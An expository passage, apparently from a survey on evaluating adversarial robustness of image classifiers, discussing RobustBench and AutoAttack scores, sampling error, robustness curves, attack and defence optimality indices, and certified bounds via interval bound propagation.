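A classifier can have both a low attack success rate and low robust accuracy, because if it is often wrong, the attacker has fewer images to flip. The table lists three CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, tested at 8/255, with the attack success rate calculated from each model's scores.

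| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson | 93.68 | 73.71 | 21.3 |
| Madry | 87.14 | 44.04 | 49.5 |
| Zhang (trained for provable robustness) | 44.73 | 32.64 | 27.0 |

Attacks succeed far less often against the Zhang model than against the Madry model, but the Madry model classifies more images correctly under attack. For the Zhang model, the measured score is a tight upper bound, since a proof covers 32.24% of the images, 0.4 points below that score.

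### Two kinds of error

The 63% comes from 1,000 images, and another 1,000 would give a slightly different score. If the images are a random sample, the usual 95% interval is

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.63 \times 0.37}{1000}} \approx \pm 0.03,$$

or about 60% to 66%. On the full CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 images, the margin falls below one point. ImageNet tests often use fewer images. *EasyRobust* (2025), which describes a toolkit for training robust models, measures clean accuracy on 50,000 ImageNet images but robust accuracy on a sample of 5,000 that RobustBench provides. For a score near 60%, that gives a margin of about 1.4 points.

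Sampling error can raise or lower the score, and it shrinks as the test set grows. The error from a weak search can only raise the score, and adding images doesn't reduce it. The Pang model from the AutoAttack comparison had 89.5% accuracy against one attack and 0% against another. With 10,000 images, the sampling interval around the first figure would be about ±0.6 points, but it wouldn't account for the adversarial examples that the first attack missed.

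Testing two models on the same images allows a more precise estimate of the gap between them than their separate intervals suggest, because only the images on which they differ affect the gap. If, out of 2,500 images, only model A withstands the attack on 104 and only model B does on 46, A leads by 2.3 points, with a margin of error of about one point. The margin around each model's own score would be nearly two points either way. Neither margin includes the random variation in score between networks trained by the same recipe.

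### Several attacks on the same images

Different attacks miss different flips. Suppose one attack flips 240 of the 900 images in the example and a second flips 210, with 180 images in both groups. Their separate robust accuracies are 66% and 69%. Together they flip $240 + 210 - 180 = 270$ images, so the combined score is 63%. It would equal the lower of the two separate scores only if the stronger attack also flipped every image that the weaker one does.

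RobustBench's instructions include a small run that shows the same thing. A model classifies 46 of 50 images correctly, and the first attack flips 19 of them, leaving 27, or 54%. The second attack runs only on those 27 and flips one more, which brings the score to 52%. (With 50 images the sampling margin is about 14 points, so the run illustrates the procedure and little else.)

Papers that list one column per attack often leave this last step out, and the reader can't calculate the combined score from the columns because they don't show whether the attacks fool the same images. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports the combined score as "ensemble accuracy". An image counts only if the model labels it correctly without an attack and under each of four attacks. The unattacked image is included because an attack sometimes causes the model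 to correct a wrong label, and a score based only on attacked images would credit the model for that.

### What RobustBench accepts

RobustBench runs AutoAttack on every model at the same budget. This fixed test is reliable only if the attack can search the model properly for adversarial examples, so RobustBench requires gradients with respect to the image that are not generally zero, a fully deterministic forward pass, and no optimisation loop inside the classifier. Gradients that vanish or vary at random could make the attack miss adversarial examples. An optimisation loop solves a small problem for each image before labelling it, so every step of an attack needs more computation and is hard to differentiate.

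A defence that breaks one of these rules may still be robust, because the rules concern how well the test works. Testing it requires an attack designed for it, and its score then depends on how good that attack is. The oscillator network starts from random states, so its forward pass isn't deterministic, and its 76.63% isn't directly comparable with the leaderboard scores.

RobustBench treats AutoAttack as one source of evidence, even for models that meet the rules. It also invites researchers to submit adaptive attacks, partly in case developers start fitting their defences to AutoAttack. It ranks each model by the lowest accuracy anyone has found for it, the "best known robust accuracy".

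This has changed the order of the top entries. MeanSparse adds a step to a trained network that suppresses small deviations of the network's internal values from their average. The table compares three networks with and without this step on the CIFAR-10 board and RobustBench's CIFAR-100 board, both at a budget of 8/255. The figures in the last column come from running Auto-PGD with a smooth function in place of the added step on the backward pass.

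| Network | Without MeanSparse | With it, AutoAttack | With it, best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson, CIFAR-10 | 73.71 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| Peng, CIFAR-10 | 71.07 | 72.08 | 68.94 |
| Wang, CIFAR-100 | 42.66 | 44.78 | 42.25 |

The extra step seems to add between 1.0 and 2.1 points under AutoAttack, but after the further attack, every network scores lower with the step than without it. RobustBench has a column that flags models for which AutoAttack's result may be unreliable. Neither of the CIFAR-10 entries with MeanSparse is flagged, but another model is, and its accuracy fell from 71.28% to 64.20%. A lead of a point or two under AutoAttack alone is therefore weak evidence that a defence helps, especially if the defence adds something hard to differentiate.

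### The best scores in late 2026

The leading CIFAR-10 entry is still the 2024 network by Bartoldson and colleagues, with 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. *Lipschitz Thinking*, an October 2026 review, also lists it as the best result. The Madry model, published in 2018, has 44.04% robust accuracy on the same test.

Much of the progress came from more data and computation. RobustBench lists the leading network as using no extra data, but notes that its training used 300 million generated images, 6,000 times the number of photographs in the CIFAR-10 training set. The fourth and fifth entries used 50 million. According to *Lipschitz Thinking*, training the leading network took more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations, and the scaling curves imply that reaching the plateau near 90% would take about $10^{30}$, a billion times as many. That projection goes far beyond the data used to fit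 the curves, so the exponent is only a rough guide. Even so, it makes it unlikely that scale alone will close the gap with the current training method.

For ImageNet at 4/255, the best scores are around 60%, and sources disagree about which model is first. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) ranks models by AutoAttack score, and its top model is a MeanSparse version of Swin-L, a large vision transformer, with 78.80% clean and 62.12% robust accuracy. A June 2026 paper gives first place on RobustBench to a different Swin-L, by Xu and colleagues. The difference is probably because RobustBench ranks models by best known accuracy. Bunzel also notes that the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024.

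Bunzel mainly examines how much clean accuracy robust models lose, which papers on defences seldom show. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier in the comparison labels 99.50% of test images correctly, almost six points more than the leading robust one. On ImageNet, the MeanSparse Swin-L is 12.2 points behind the best ordinary classifier. Some of that gap comes from comparing different kinds of network. When robust models are matched with ordinary networks of the same or a related design, their clean accuracy is lower by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. About half of the matches are only approximate, and all of the approximate ones are on the CIFAR datasets.

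Bunzel declines to merge clean and robust accuracy into one number, because any such merger hides the trade-off. Someone who can guess how often attacks occur can still work out which model makes fewer mistakes. If a share $q$ of the inputs comes from attackers who find a flip whenever one exists, overall accuracy is

$$(1-q)\times\text{clean accuracy} + q\times\text{robust accuracy}.$$

RobustBench includes an ordinary network with 94.78% clean and 0% robust accuracy. The leading robust network makes fewer mistakes than this network once more than 1.5% of inputs are attacks. The threshold is 7.3% against the best ordinary classifier, assuming that its robust accuracy is also zero. MixedNUTS, a leaderboard entry that combines a robust and a non-robust classifier, has 95.19% clean and 69.71% robust accuracy, and makes fewer mistakes than the leading robust network as long as attacks are less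 than about 27% of inputs. These comparisons count all mistakes equally and assume that attackers choose pictures at random, but attackers who can choose their starting picture will pick one whose label they can flip.

### What a cheaper test changes

A full AutoAttack run on a large network takes a lot of computation, so many researchers shorten it. In *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, Wang (2026) tested CIFAR models on a fixed quarter of the test images, reduced each gradient attack from 100 steps to 40, and left out FAB, the minimum-norm attack, considering it too weak to matter for these models. Wang estimates that the resulting scores are about 0.5 points higher than the leaderboard's.

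| CIFAR-10 model | Leaderboard, robust | Shortened test, robust | Leaderboard, clean | Shortened test, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson | 73.71 | 74.1 | 93.68 | 93.7 |
| Wang (2023) | 70.69 | 71.3 | 93.25 | 93.4 |
| Cui | 67.73 | 67.7 | 92.16 | 92.9 |
| Jia | 57.61 | 58.0 | 85.66 | 85.3 |

Using fewer steps and fewer attacks can only leave the result on a given image the same or turn a failure into a pass, but the choice of images can move the score either way. With no attack, the choice of images raises the accuracy of Cui's model by 0.7 points and lowers that of Jia's by 0.4, so its effect is about as large as the half point. These figures therefore don't show how much of the half point comes from the weaker search.

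Wang argues that the shortcuts don't affect comparisons because every model gets the same test, but this holds only for models that are equally easy to search. A defence that makes the search harder gains more from fewer steps, and Wang proposes such a defence. It adds a second classifier that assigns each image to the nearest class prototype, an average of the features of images in that class. On Bartoldson's network, it raised robust accuracy from 74.1% to 76.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 93.7% to 91.9%.

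Wang recognised that ordinary attacks would overstate the defence's robustness and attacked it through two stand-in models, then with Square Attack. This is a better test than AutoAttack alone. But the prototypes depend partly on the other images in the same batch, so a picture's label can change with the batch it is in. The definition of robust accuracy assumes that $f$ depends only on the picture, whereas this model's score depends partly on how the tester grouped the images. The experience with MeanSparse is another reason to wait for an outside attack before treating 76.4% as a record.

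Small differences on ImageNet need the same caution. In Wang's test on 5,000 images, the Xu model scored 58.3% and a MeanSparse model that ranked sixth on RobustBench scored 58.5%, a difference of ten images.

### Mislabelled images planted in the training set

A robust accuracy of 63% is an average, and gives no idea of how small a change would flip the most fragile images. Jung and Szyller set out to look for the weakest cases by planting them. They borrowed the method from privacy research, where an auditor adds marked records, called canaries, to the training data and checks what the trained model reveals about them. Their audit has four steps:

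1. Train a reference model on the unaltered data. For each training image, take the lead $m(x)$ of the correct label over the runner-up, and subtract the most that an L∞ perturbation could remove if the model were linear, which gives $m(x) - \varepsilon\lVert\nabla_x m(x)\rVert_1$. A low value suggests that the image is close to the boundary.
2. Choose the 1% of images with the lowest values, about 500 on CIFAR-10. Leave the pictures as they are, but change each label to the runner-up.
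3. Train a new model on this data with the defence under test.
4. Take the canaries to which the new model gives the planted label, and run a 20-step targeted attack that tries to restore the original one.

The table gives results, in percent, for three forms of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. TRADES is a variant that explicitly balances clean accuracy against robustness.

| Training | Robust accuracy | Attack success on test images | Canaries learned | Learned canaries restored |
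|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry | 51.31 | 36.82 | 67.40 | 91.10 |
| MART | 52.72 | 35.49 | 80.60 | 88.59 |
| TRADES | 49.79 | 38.65 | 98.00 | 64.29 |

Planting the canaries changed robust accuracy by less than two points, and raised it for the Madry model. On that model, the attack restored 61% of the learned canaries at 4/255, half the budget. The three models' robust accuracies are within three points of each other, but their restoration rates differ by up to 27 points.

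Jung and Szyller read the gap between 36.82% and 91.10% as evidence of failures that the standard test misses, but the two figures are less directly comparable than they look. A canary is, for example, a picture of a cat that the model has been trained to call a dog. When the attack restores "cat", it changes a wrong answer to the right one, which is nearly the opposite of what an ordinary adversarial example does. This should be easy, because the correctly labelled cat pictures near the canary all push the model towards "cat".

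Their control experiment supports this. With TRADES, they planted canaries at random, with random wrong labels. The model learned 17.6% of these. The attack restored 52.27% of the learned canaries and succeeded on 38.78% of test images. About half of the gap for TRADES therefore appears without any search for weak spots. Correctly labelled training images with equally low margins would make a better control.

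The audit doesn't lower the upper bound for any published model, since it trains new models and attacks different images. It does show that models with nearly equal robust accuracy can differ greatly in how easily an attack can change a false label they learned, which matters because real training sets contain wrong labels too. A single flip inside the proved radius refutes a proof of robustness for an image, but no single flip refutes a robust accuracy of 51%, which already allows for failures on 49% of images. Jung and Szyller ran the audit on two defences that come with such proofs and found no restored label inside any canary's proved radius, although those radii were much smaller than for ordinary images.

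### What a high score implies about the rest of image space

Robust accuracy covers only the surroundings of test photographs. Salvatore and colleagues looked at everything else that a network accepts. For a class $c$, they consider the set of all images to which the network gives that class with more than 90% confidence:

$$\{x \in [0,1]^d : p(c \mid x) > 0.9\}.$$

To sample from the set, they start with random noise and follow the gradient until the confidence passes 90%. They then estimate how many dimensions the samples occupy. One of their two measures uses the variances $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_d$ of the samples along their principal directions:

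$$\frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}.$$

It equals 1 if the samples vary along a single line and $d$ if they vary equally in every direction. It was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, and about 10 for the real photographs in a class. The other measure, which uses the distances between neighbouring samples, was at least 500 for the network and about 20 for photographs. So nearly any direction in image space leads to pictures that the network classifies as a cat with high confidence but that would look like noise to people.

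Salvatore and colleagues propose that adversarial examples exist because the "cat" set fills almost the whole space, so every dog image is close to it. They predicted that networks with lower-dimensional sets would be more robust, and confirmed this across 18 networks. Even the most robust of these networks had sets of far higher dimension than real photographs, except for a few classes. Samples from those classes' sets began to look to people like the right class.

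The correlation seems sound, but the direction of cause is harder to establish. The samples begin as noise, which spreads across all 3,072 dimensions. An ordinary network reaches 90% confidence after a slight change to the noise, so its samples keep most of that spread. A robust network requires a larger change, so its samples keep less of it. Part of the correlation may therefore reflect the fact that robust networks resist small changes. The 90% threshold also means something different for the two kinds of network, since robust ones average only 60% to 70% confidence on the CIFAR-10 images they classify correctly.

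A geometric model in the same paper supports the direction of the effect but not its size. It represents the set as an ellipsoid and computes the squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid. This falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional one. Even the smaller value is a distance of about 7, four times the longest change that an L∞ budget of 8/255 permits on CIFAR-10.

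Reznik and colleagues tested whether robust networks divide pictures into categories as people do. They took four ImageNet networks, all adversarially trained at 4/255, with accuracies under AutoAttack from 42.2% to 62.3%. For each pair of networks, they searched the inputs of BigGAN, an image generator, to find images that the two networks confidently put in different classes, such as "lion" and "race car". The search used only the networks' outputs, so masked gradients could not affect it. Sixty people then chose between the two classes for the resulting 1,008 images, with ten people judging each image.

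Each network predicted individual choices with 48.6% to 51.3% accuracy on the images built to make two networks disagree. The majority of the other participants predicted those choices with 85.0% to 86.8% accuracy, so the images weren't ambiguous to people. The networks' 50% average follows from the design, because each person had to pick one of two networks' conflicting answers and so agreed with exactly one of them. The design still allowed one network to do better than the others, but none did, not even the most robust of the four, whose accuracy under AutoAttack was up to 20 points higher.

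The generator made these pictures from scratch, so they have no original photograph around which to define a norm ball. A network with perfect robust accuracy at 4/255 could therefore do just as badly on them. The study tests the broader claim that robust networks categorize images as people do, which robust accuracy does not measure.

Reznik and colleagues also showed the pictures to 17 other robust networks from RobustBench that had not been used to generate them, so the design did not hold these networks to 50%. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. All 17 networks were also adversarially trained on ImageNet, so they may share some of the weaknesses that the search exploited, and the gap could well be smaller on pictures chosen another way.

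## Smallest perturbations and robustness curves

Robust accuracy records only whether an image's label flips within the budget. At 8/255, an image that flips after a change of 1/255 counts the same as one that holds out until 7/255. To separate them, an evaluator can measure the smallest perturbation that flips each image's label:

$$r(x) = \min\big\{\lVert\delta\rVert : x+\delta\in[0,1]^d,\ f(x+\delta)\ne y\big\}.$$

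An image that the classifier gets wrong from the start has $r = 0$. Robust accuracy at a budget $\varepsilon$ is then the share of images whose smallest perturbation is larger than $\varepsilon$:

$$R(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{i : r(x_i) > \varepsilon\}.$$

The robustness–perturbation curve plots robust accuracy against $\varepsilon$. On $n$ test images, it starts at clean accuracy and drops by $1/n$ each time the budget reaches another image's smallest perturbation. Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019) gave an early formal definition in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, using error instead of accuracy.

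### Five images and two models

Suppose two models each classify the same five images correctly. The table gives their smallest perturbations in units of 1/255.

| Model | Smallest perturbations | Score at 4 | Score at 6 | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1, 9, 9 | 40% | 40% | 4.2 | 1 |
| B | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 100% | 0% | 5 | 5 |

Model B looks far better than model A at a budget of 4 and far worse at 6. B has the higher mean and median, although an attacker with a budget of 6 flips all its labels. The median is the budget at which half the images have had their labels flipped, so model A's median would stay at 1 even if no perturbation could flip the labels of the last two images.

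The mean equals the area under the whole curve. Each image adds $1/n$ to the height of the curve until the budget reaches $r(x_i)$, so it contributes a strip of height $1/n$ and length $r(x_i)$:

$$\int_0^\infty R(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \int_0^\infty \mathbf{1}[r(x_i)>\varepsilon]\,d\varepsilon = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n r(x_i).$$

Model A's curve has height 1 up to a budget of 1 and height 0.4 from there to 9, so the area under it is $1 + 0.4\times 8 = 4.2$.

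Sorting the distances from one run of a minimum-norm attack gives the whole robustness curve. A fixed-budget attack has to run again at each budget or search for the smallest budget that works on each image. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends extending the curve until accuracy reaches zero.

### How far off the measured distances are

The distance an attack finds can be longer than the true smallest distance but never shorter, so the measured robustness curve lies on or above the true one at every budget, and the measured mean distance is an upper bound on the true mean.

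For very small networks, exact solvers can find the smallest adversarial perturbation. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) ran one on an MNIST network with about 20,000 weights, with ten digits and nine target labels per digit. Under L∞, the solver finished 38 of the 90 cases. In those, the Carlini–Wagner attack came within about 12% of the minimum on average. In many cases across the study, however, the nearest adversarial example was 30% or 40% closer than the one the attack had found. The attack had followed the gradient to a local minimum, and random restarts didn't help much.

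Pooling several attacks gives a closer estimate of the smallest perturbation. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, took the shortest L∞ distance found by any of a set of attacks for each of about 2,250 images per dataset. On average, this distance exceeded the minimum by 4.1% on MNIST and 2.2% on CIFAR-10. These averages exclude images for which a solver could not confirm the minimum (12% on MNIST and 16% on CIFAR-10), which may also be harder for attacks. The networks had at most about 80,000 parameters, and those trained on CIFAR-10 classified at most 56% of clean images correctly.

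On larger networks, the error can differ greatly between models. An error of the same few per cent on every model would stretch all the curves alike and leave their order unchanged. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, tested 42 pretrained image networks at an L2 budget of 0.25, first with ten steps of PGD and then with 200. With the longer attack, one vision transformer's accuracy on the images it classified correctly without an attack fell from 60.1% to 8.4%, while another's fell by only 2.0 points.

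The score under the short attack was almost uncorrelated with the later drop (rank correlation −0.006). A better warning sign was the extra reduction in the correct label's lead from taking ten steps instead of one, relative to the reduction that a linear approximation predicts (rank correlation 0.81). So before trusting that two measured curves cross, an evaluator should check that the curves don't change when the attack takes more steps.

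### Evidence that the order changes

Dong, Fu and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*, used 15 attacks and 16 models to make an early experimental case for robustness curves. On CIFAR-10, the TRADES model beat a model with ordinary adversarial training at an L∞ budget of 0.05 but lost to it at 0.15. The usual summaries, median distance and accuracy at a single budget, don't show this reversal. Under one iterated attack, both favored TRADES, with a median distance of 0.037 against 0.030 and an accuracy at 8/255 of 56.8% against 48.3%.

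However, 0.15 is about 38/255, and it is unclear what a flip means at that size. In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) measured a smallest L∞ distance of 0.27 between CIFAR-10 pictures of different classes. They treat 0.27 as the budget from which any classifier has to trade accuracy against robustness. But the conflict begins at half that, about 34/255, because the picture midway between the closest pair is then within budget of both and can have only one label. No classifier can score 100% under the standard rule at that budget or above.

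Risse and colleagues also found that the ranking of networks changed at ordinary budgets. The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 test images that four small networks classified correctly under PGD. The KW training method uses a robust loss, and the MMR method pushes decision boundaries away from the training images.

| L∞ budget | Adversarial training | KW | MMR with adversarial training | MMR for L1 and L∞ |
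|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 62 | 57 | 58 | 46 |
| 4/255 | 32 | 43 | 37 | 26 |
| 8/255 | 8 | 27 | 16 | 9 |

The adversarially trained network goes from first place to last. Testing at a few more budgets helps in practice, but it can't rule out such changes in principle. Risse and colleagues proved that for any finite list of budgets, and any choice of which of two classifiers scores higher at each one, some data and some pair of classifiers produce that pattern.

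Of 22 robustness papers from three conferences in 2019 and 2020, they counted 12 that reported a single budget.

### Scoring an attack against a pool

Since nobody knows the true distances for a large network, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, compare each attack with the best that a pool of attacks can do together. For each image they keep the shortest distance that any attack in the pool found. The curve drawn from these distances is the attack frontier. It reaches zero at some budget $\varepsilon_0$. Let $A_a$ be the area under one attack's curve from 0 to $\varepsilon_0$, and $A_*$ the area under the frontier. The score, now called the Attack Optimality Index (AOI), is

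$$\mathrm{AOI} = \frac{R(0)\,\varepsilon_0 - A_a}{R(0)\,\varepsilon_0 - A_*}.$$

The rectangle $R(0)\,\varepsilon_0$ is the area left by an attack that never succeeds, which scores 0. An attack that matches the frontier scores 1.

Suppose the pool's best distances for model A are 1, 1, 1, 9 and 9, and one attack finds 2, 2, 2, 9 and 10. Then $\varepsilon_0 = 9$ and $A_* = 4.2$. The measurement stops at 9, so the attack's area is $(2+2+2+9+9)/5 = 4.8$. Its AOI is $(9-4.8)/(9-4.2)$, or 87.5%, even though the distances it found for the three most fragile images are twice the pool's best. Adding a sixth image, for which the pool and the attack both find a distance of 100, raises the AOI to 99.2%. An attack can therefore score in the high nineties despite sizeable errors on fragile images.

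Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks, allowing each 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. No attack averaged 100% across the models. Scores also depended on the implementation. On CIFAR-10, the L1 version of Auto-PGD scored 90.9% in its developers' code and about 26% in another library, where a default of five random starts instead of one used up the passes too early.

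### Ensembles with a fixed number of queries

In *Adversarial Frontiers*, published in July 2026, Scionis and colleagues combine attacks instead of ranking them individually. Their pool contains seven minimum-norm attacks, including a new version of Auto-PGD that adjusts the budget for each image as it searches. Most can restart from random points, and all can target any of the nine most likely wrong labels. Each run can use at most 1,000 queries, where a query is one forward or backward pass.

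A program builds the ensemble greedily, repeatedly adding whichever block of queries raises the average AOI most per query, until the ensemble reaches 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries. Each larger ensemble extends the smaller one, so an evaluator can stop early and resume later. Scionis and colleagues used 30 models, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, with 1,000 images per model and norm. They chose the ensembles on 17 of the models and tested them on the other 13.

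| | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean AOI on the 13 test models, 4,000 queries | 97.83% | 98.83% | 99.29% |
| The same, 12,000 queries | 98.94% | 99.56% | 99.57% |
| Test models on which the AOI at 12,000 equals or beats AutoAttack's | 13 of 13 | 12 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| All models on which accuracy at the standard budget is as low as under AutoAttack, or lower | 20 of 30 | 29 of 30 | 13 of 30 |

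Under L0, where AutoAttack has no version, the largest ensemble's AOI on the test models ranged from 98.1% to 99.8%.

The comparison over whole curves slightly favours the ensembles. AutoAttack gives one point per run, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets and joined the points with straight lines. Where the real curve lies below these lines, AutoAttack looks weaker than it is. The bottom row avoids this problem and shows a clear gain for the ensembles under L2, where one ImageNet model's accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the ensemble. Under L∞, AutoAttack still found more flips on 17 of the 30 models. It also needs fewer queries for a single budget, at most 7,566 in the L2 tests, because it stops attacking an image once the label flips.

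Scionis and colleagues suggest a way to use fewer queries when comparing a new defence with an established one. If the new defence's curve after 4,000 queries already lies below the established defence's curve after 12,000, they reject the new defence, since further queries can only lower its curve. This shows that the new defence does worse against this ensemble, but not that it is less robust, because the established defence's curve is also an upper bound and a different attack might lower it further.

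### An index for defences

Scionis and colleagues rank the models without choosing a budget. For each image, they take the largest distance that any model in the pool achieved. The curve of these distances is the defence frontier. A model's Defense Optimality Index (DOI) is the area under its own curve divided by the area under the frontier.

In the five-image example, the best distances are 5, 5, 5, 9 and 9, with a mean of 6.6. Model A's DOI is $4.2/6.6$, or 64%, and model B's is $5/6.6$, or 76%. The frontier combines the best distances from several models, so there may be no single model that reaches it.

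The area under a full curve is the mean distance, and the frontier's area is the same for every model in the pool, so ranking models by DOI is the same as ranking them by mean measured distance. The table gives the DOI, in percent, of six CIFAR-10 models whose scores at the standard budgets differed widely between norms.

| Trained against | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ (Gowal) | 36.0 | 25.5 | 54.2 | 87.7 |
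| L∞ (Rade) | 23.5 | 24.2 | 56.4 | 70.7 |
| L2 (Rade) | 50.1 | 64.1 | 82.0 | 54.5 |
| L1 (Jiang) | 63.4 | 81.9 | 73.9 | 43.3 |
| L1, L2 and L∞ (Maini) | 64.6 | 60.0 | 60.4 | 45.6 |
| L0 (Zhong) | 72.2 | 17.3 | 19.9 | 13.5 |

The Gowal model ranks first of 20 under L∞ and sixteenth under L2. An index that needs no budget still needs a norm.

### How unstable the rankings are

Scionis and colleagues also used AutoAttack to rank the models at ten perturbation budgets in each norm. Under L2 on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 models shifted by at least five places in the ranking across those budgets. Under L∞ on ImageNet, all ten models shifted by at least two places.

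Changes in rank exaggerate the differences between models. At the standard L2 budget of 0.5, eleven of the CIFAR-10 models score between 62.2% and 70.4% against the largest ensemble, and only 3.4 points separate ninth place from fourteenth. With 1,000 images, part of these differences is sampling error. The range of budgets also matters, because at very small budgets the ranking mostly follows clean accuracy.

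It is more useful to compare the order at 0.5 with the order by DOI. Only two of the 20 models move more than four places. The Jiang model rises from fourteenth to third and the Maini model from fifteenth to seventh. Both models' training included L1 attacks, and their L2 curves start lower than those of the leading L∞-trained models but fall more slowly.

Under L∞, Scionis and colleagues found only one pair of models, both on ImageNet, whose curves cross beyond the standard budget. Their scores imply other crossings, above or below that budget. On CIFAR-10, the Gowal model scores 66.7% at 8/255 and Cui's scores 67.9%, but the Gowal model has the higher DOI, 87.7% to 83.8%. Its curve could not enclose a larger area if it were lower everywhere, so the two must cross somewhere. Even so, ranking the CIFAR-10 models by DOI instead of by their scores at 8/255 moves none of them more than two places.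 Most of the strong L∞ models were trained against L∞ attacks, which probably gives their curves similar shapes. The case against a single budget is therefore strongest for models trained in different ways, and weak for the L∞ leaderboard on CIFAR-10.

### What the mean distance rewards

If model A's distances change from 1, 1, 1, 9, 9 to 1, 1, 1, 12, 12, its scores at 4 and 6 stay at 40% and its median stays at 1. But its mean rises to 5.4, and it overtakes B on DOI, by 69% to 64%. The two images that were already hard to flip have become harder, while the other three still flip at a distance of 1. Average certified radius, a mean of proved distances, has a similar bias towards easy images (those that are hard to flip), as Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) showed in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*.

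The index may also reward robustness where it is no longer desirable, because a large enough perturbation may change what the picture shows. The area runs up to the largest distance for any image in any model, and a step from 40/255 to 41/255 gets the same weight as one from 1/255 to 2/255.

A weak search can distort the mean distance more than robust accuracy. If every attack does badly on one image out of 1,000, robust accuracy at a given budget is wrong by at most 0.1 percentage points, but the error in the mean grows with the distance the attacks report. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their pool contains only white-box gradient attacks and so cannot fairly test defences that mask gradients. The DOI order stayed the same from 4,000 to 12,000 queries in six of the eight combinations of norm and dataset. This suggests that the order doesn't depend much on the number of queries,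 but it is little evidence of how attacks of another kind would affect it.

Adding a model to the pool that does better on some images raises the frontier and lowers every other model's DOI, but leaves their order unchanged. A DOI of 80% therefore means little without a list of the models in the pool. The mean distance in pixel units gives the same order and doesn't depend on the pool.

An evaluator can limit the influence of very large distances by computing the area under the curve only up to a cap $c$, which equals the mean of $\min(r(x_i), c)$. With a cap of 8, the changed model A scores 3.8 and model B scores 5, so B leads again. The evaluator then has to justify the choice of cap, as with $\varepsilon$. Showing the full curve avoids both choices, though readers may still disagree about which of two crossing curves is better.

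### When one budget is enough

Sometimes the application fixes the budget. In the ballot study, Mahmood and colleagues judged that voters would notice changes above 16/255 on paper. An election official who accepts that limit needs to know the scanner's accuracy at 16/255, and gains nothing from resistance to larger changes, which voters would notice. If the limit in the five-image example were 6/255, model A would be the right choice despite its lower mean and median.

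Using a single budget also makes sense when computation or researchers' time is limited. A new defence may need an attack designed for it, and a strong attack at one justified budget is better evidence than a weak one at every budget. In tests by Huang and colleagues, 17 of the 42 networks lost at least 20 points when the attack ran for 200 steps instead of ten at the same $\varepsilon$.

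## Certified and probabilistic robustness

A failed attack doesn't settle whether an image is robust, but a proof can. Certified accuracy at a budget $\varepsilon$ is the share of test images for which a proof shows that the classifier gives the correct label under every allowed perturbation. Proof methods often fail on images that are in fact robust, so certified accuracy is a lower bound. For one classifier, one set of images, and one norm and budget,

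$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; R(\varepsilon) \;\le\; \text{accuracy under attack}.$$

Certificates share the assumption that the true class stays the same throughout the budget.

The two bounds can be very close. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports a CIFAR-10 network with a certified accuracy of 35.84% and an AutoAttack accuracy of 36.69% at an L∞ budget of 8/255, which leaves fewer than one image in a hundred undecided. Another network in the paper has bounds of 65.08% and 68.39% at 2/255.

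For an ordinary adversarially trained network, the lower bound may be useless. One with the same architecture kept 41.99% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, but the proof program verified none of the first ten images within a limit of 1,000 seconds each. Melis and colleagues put its certified accuracy at about zero. Ten failures are weak evidence for that figure, because the true share of verifiable images could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. Even if the certified accuracy were zero, that would only show that the network is hard to analyse.

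### Bound propagation

Exact solvers can decide whether a flip exists, but their running time can grow exponentially. Interval bound propagation is much faster and less precise. It carries a range of possible values through the network:

1. Give each pixel value the range from $x_i-\varepsilon$ to $x_i+\varepsilon$.
2. For each unit in the next layer, compute the smallest and largest weighted sums that these ranges allow. If the ranges have centres $\mu$ and half-widths $r$, the new centres are $W\mu+b$ and the new half-widths are $|W|r$.
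3. Apply the activation function to both ends. The common ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero.
4. Repeat up to the final scores. Jung and Szyller certify an image if the lower bound on the correct label's lead is positive against every other label.

The ranges are usually too wide because the method bounds each unit separately, even when units depend on the same pixels. Take two pixel values, $x_1 = 0.5$ and $x_2 = 0.2$, with a budget of 0.1. One unit computes $u = x_1+x_2$, another computes $v = x_1$, and the correct label leads by $u-v$. The range of $u$ is 0.5 to 0.9 and that of $v$ is 0.4 to 0.6, so the method's lower bound on the lead is −0.1 and it can't certify the label. The lead actually equals $x_2$, which never falls below 0.1. In a deep network, such errors build up from layer to layer.

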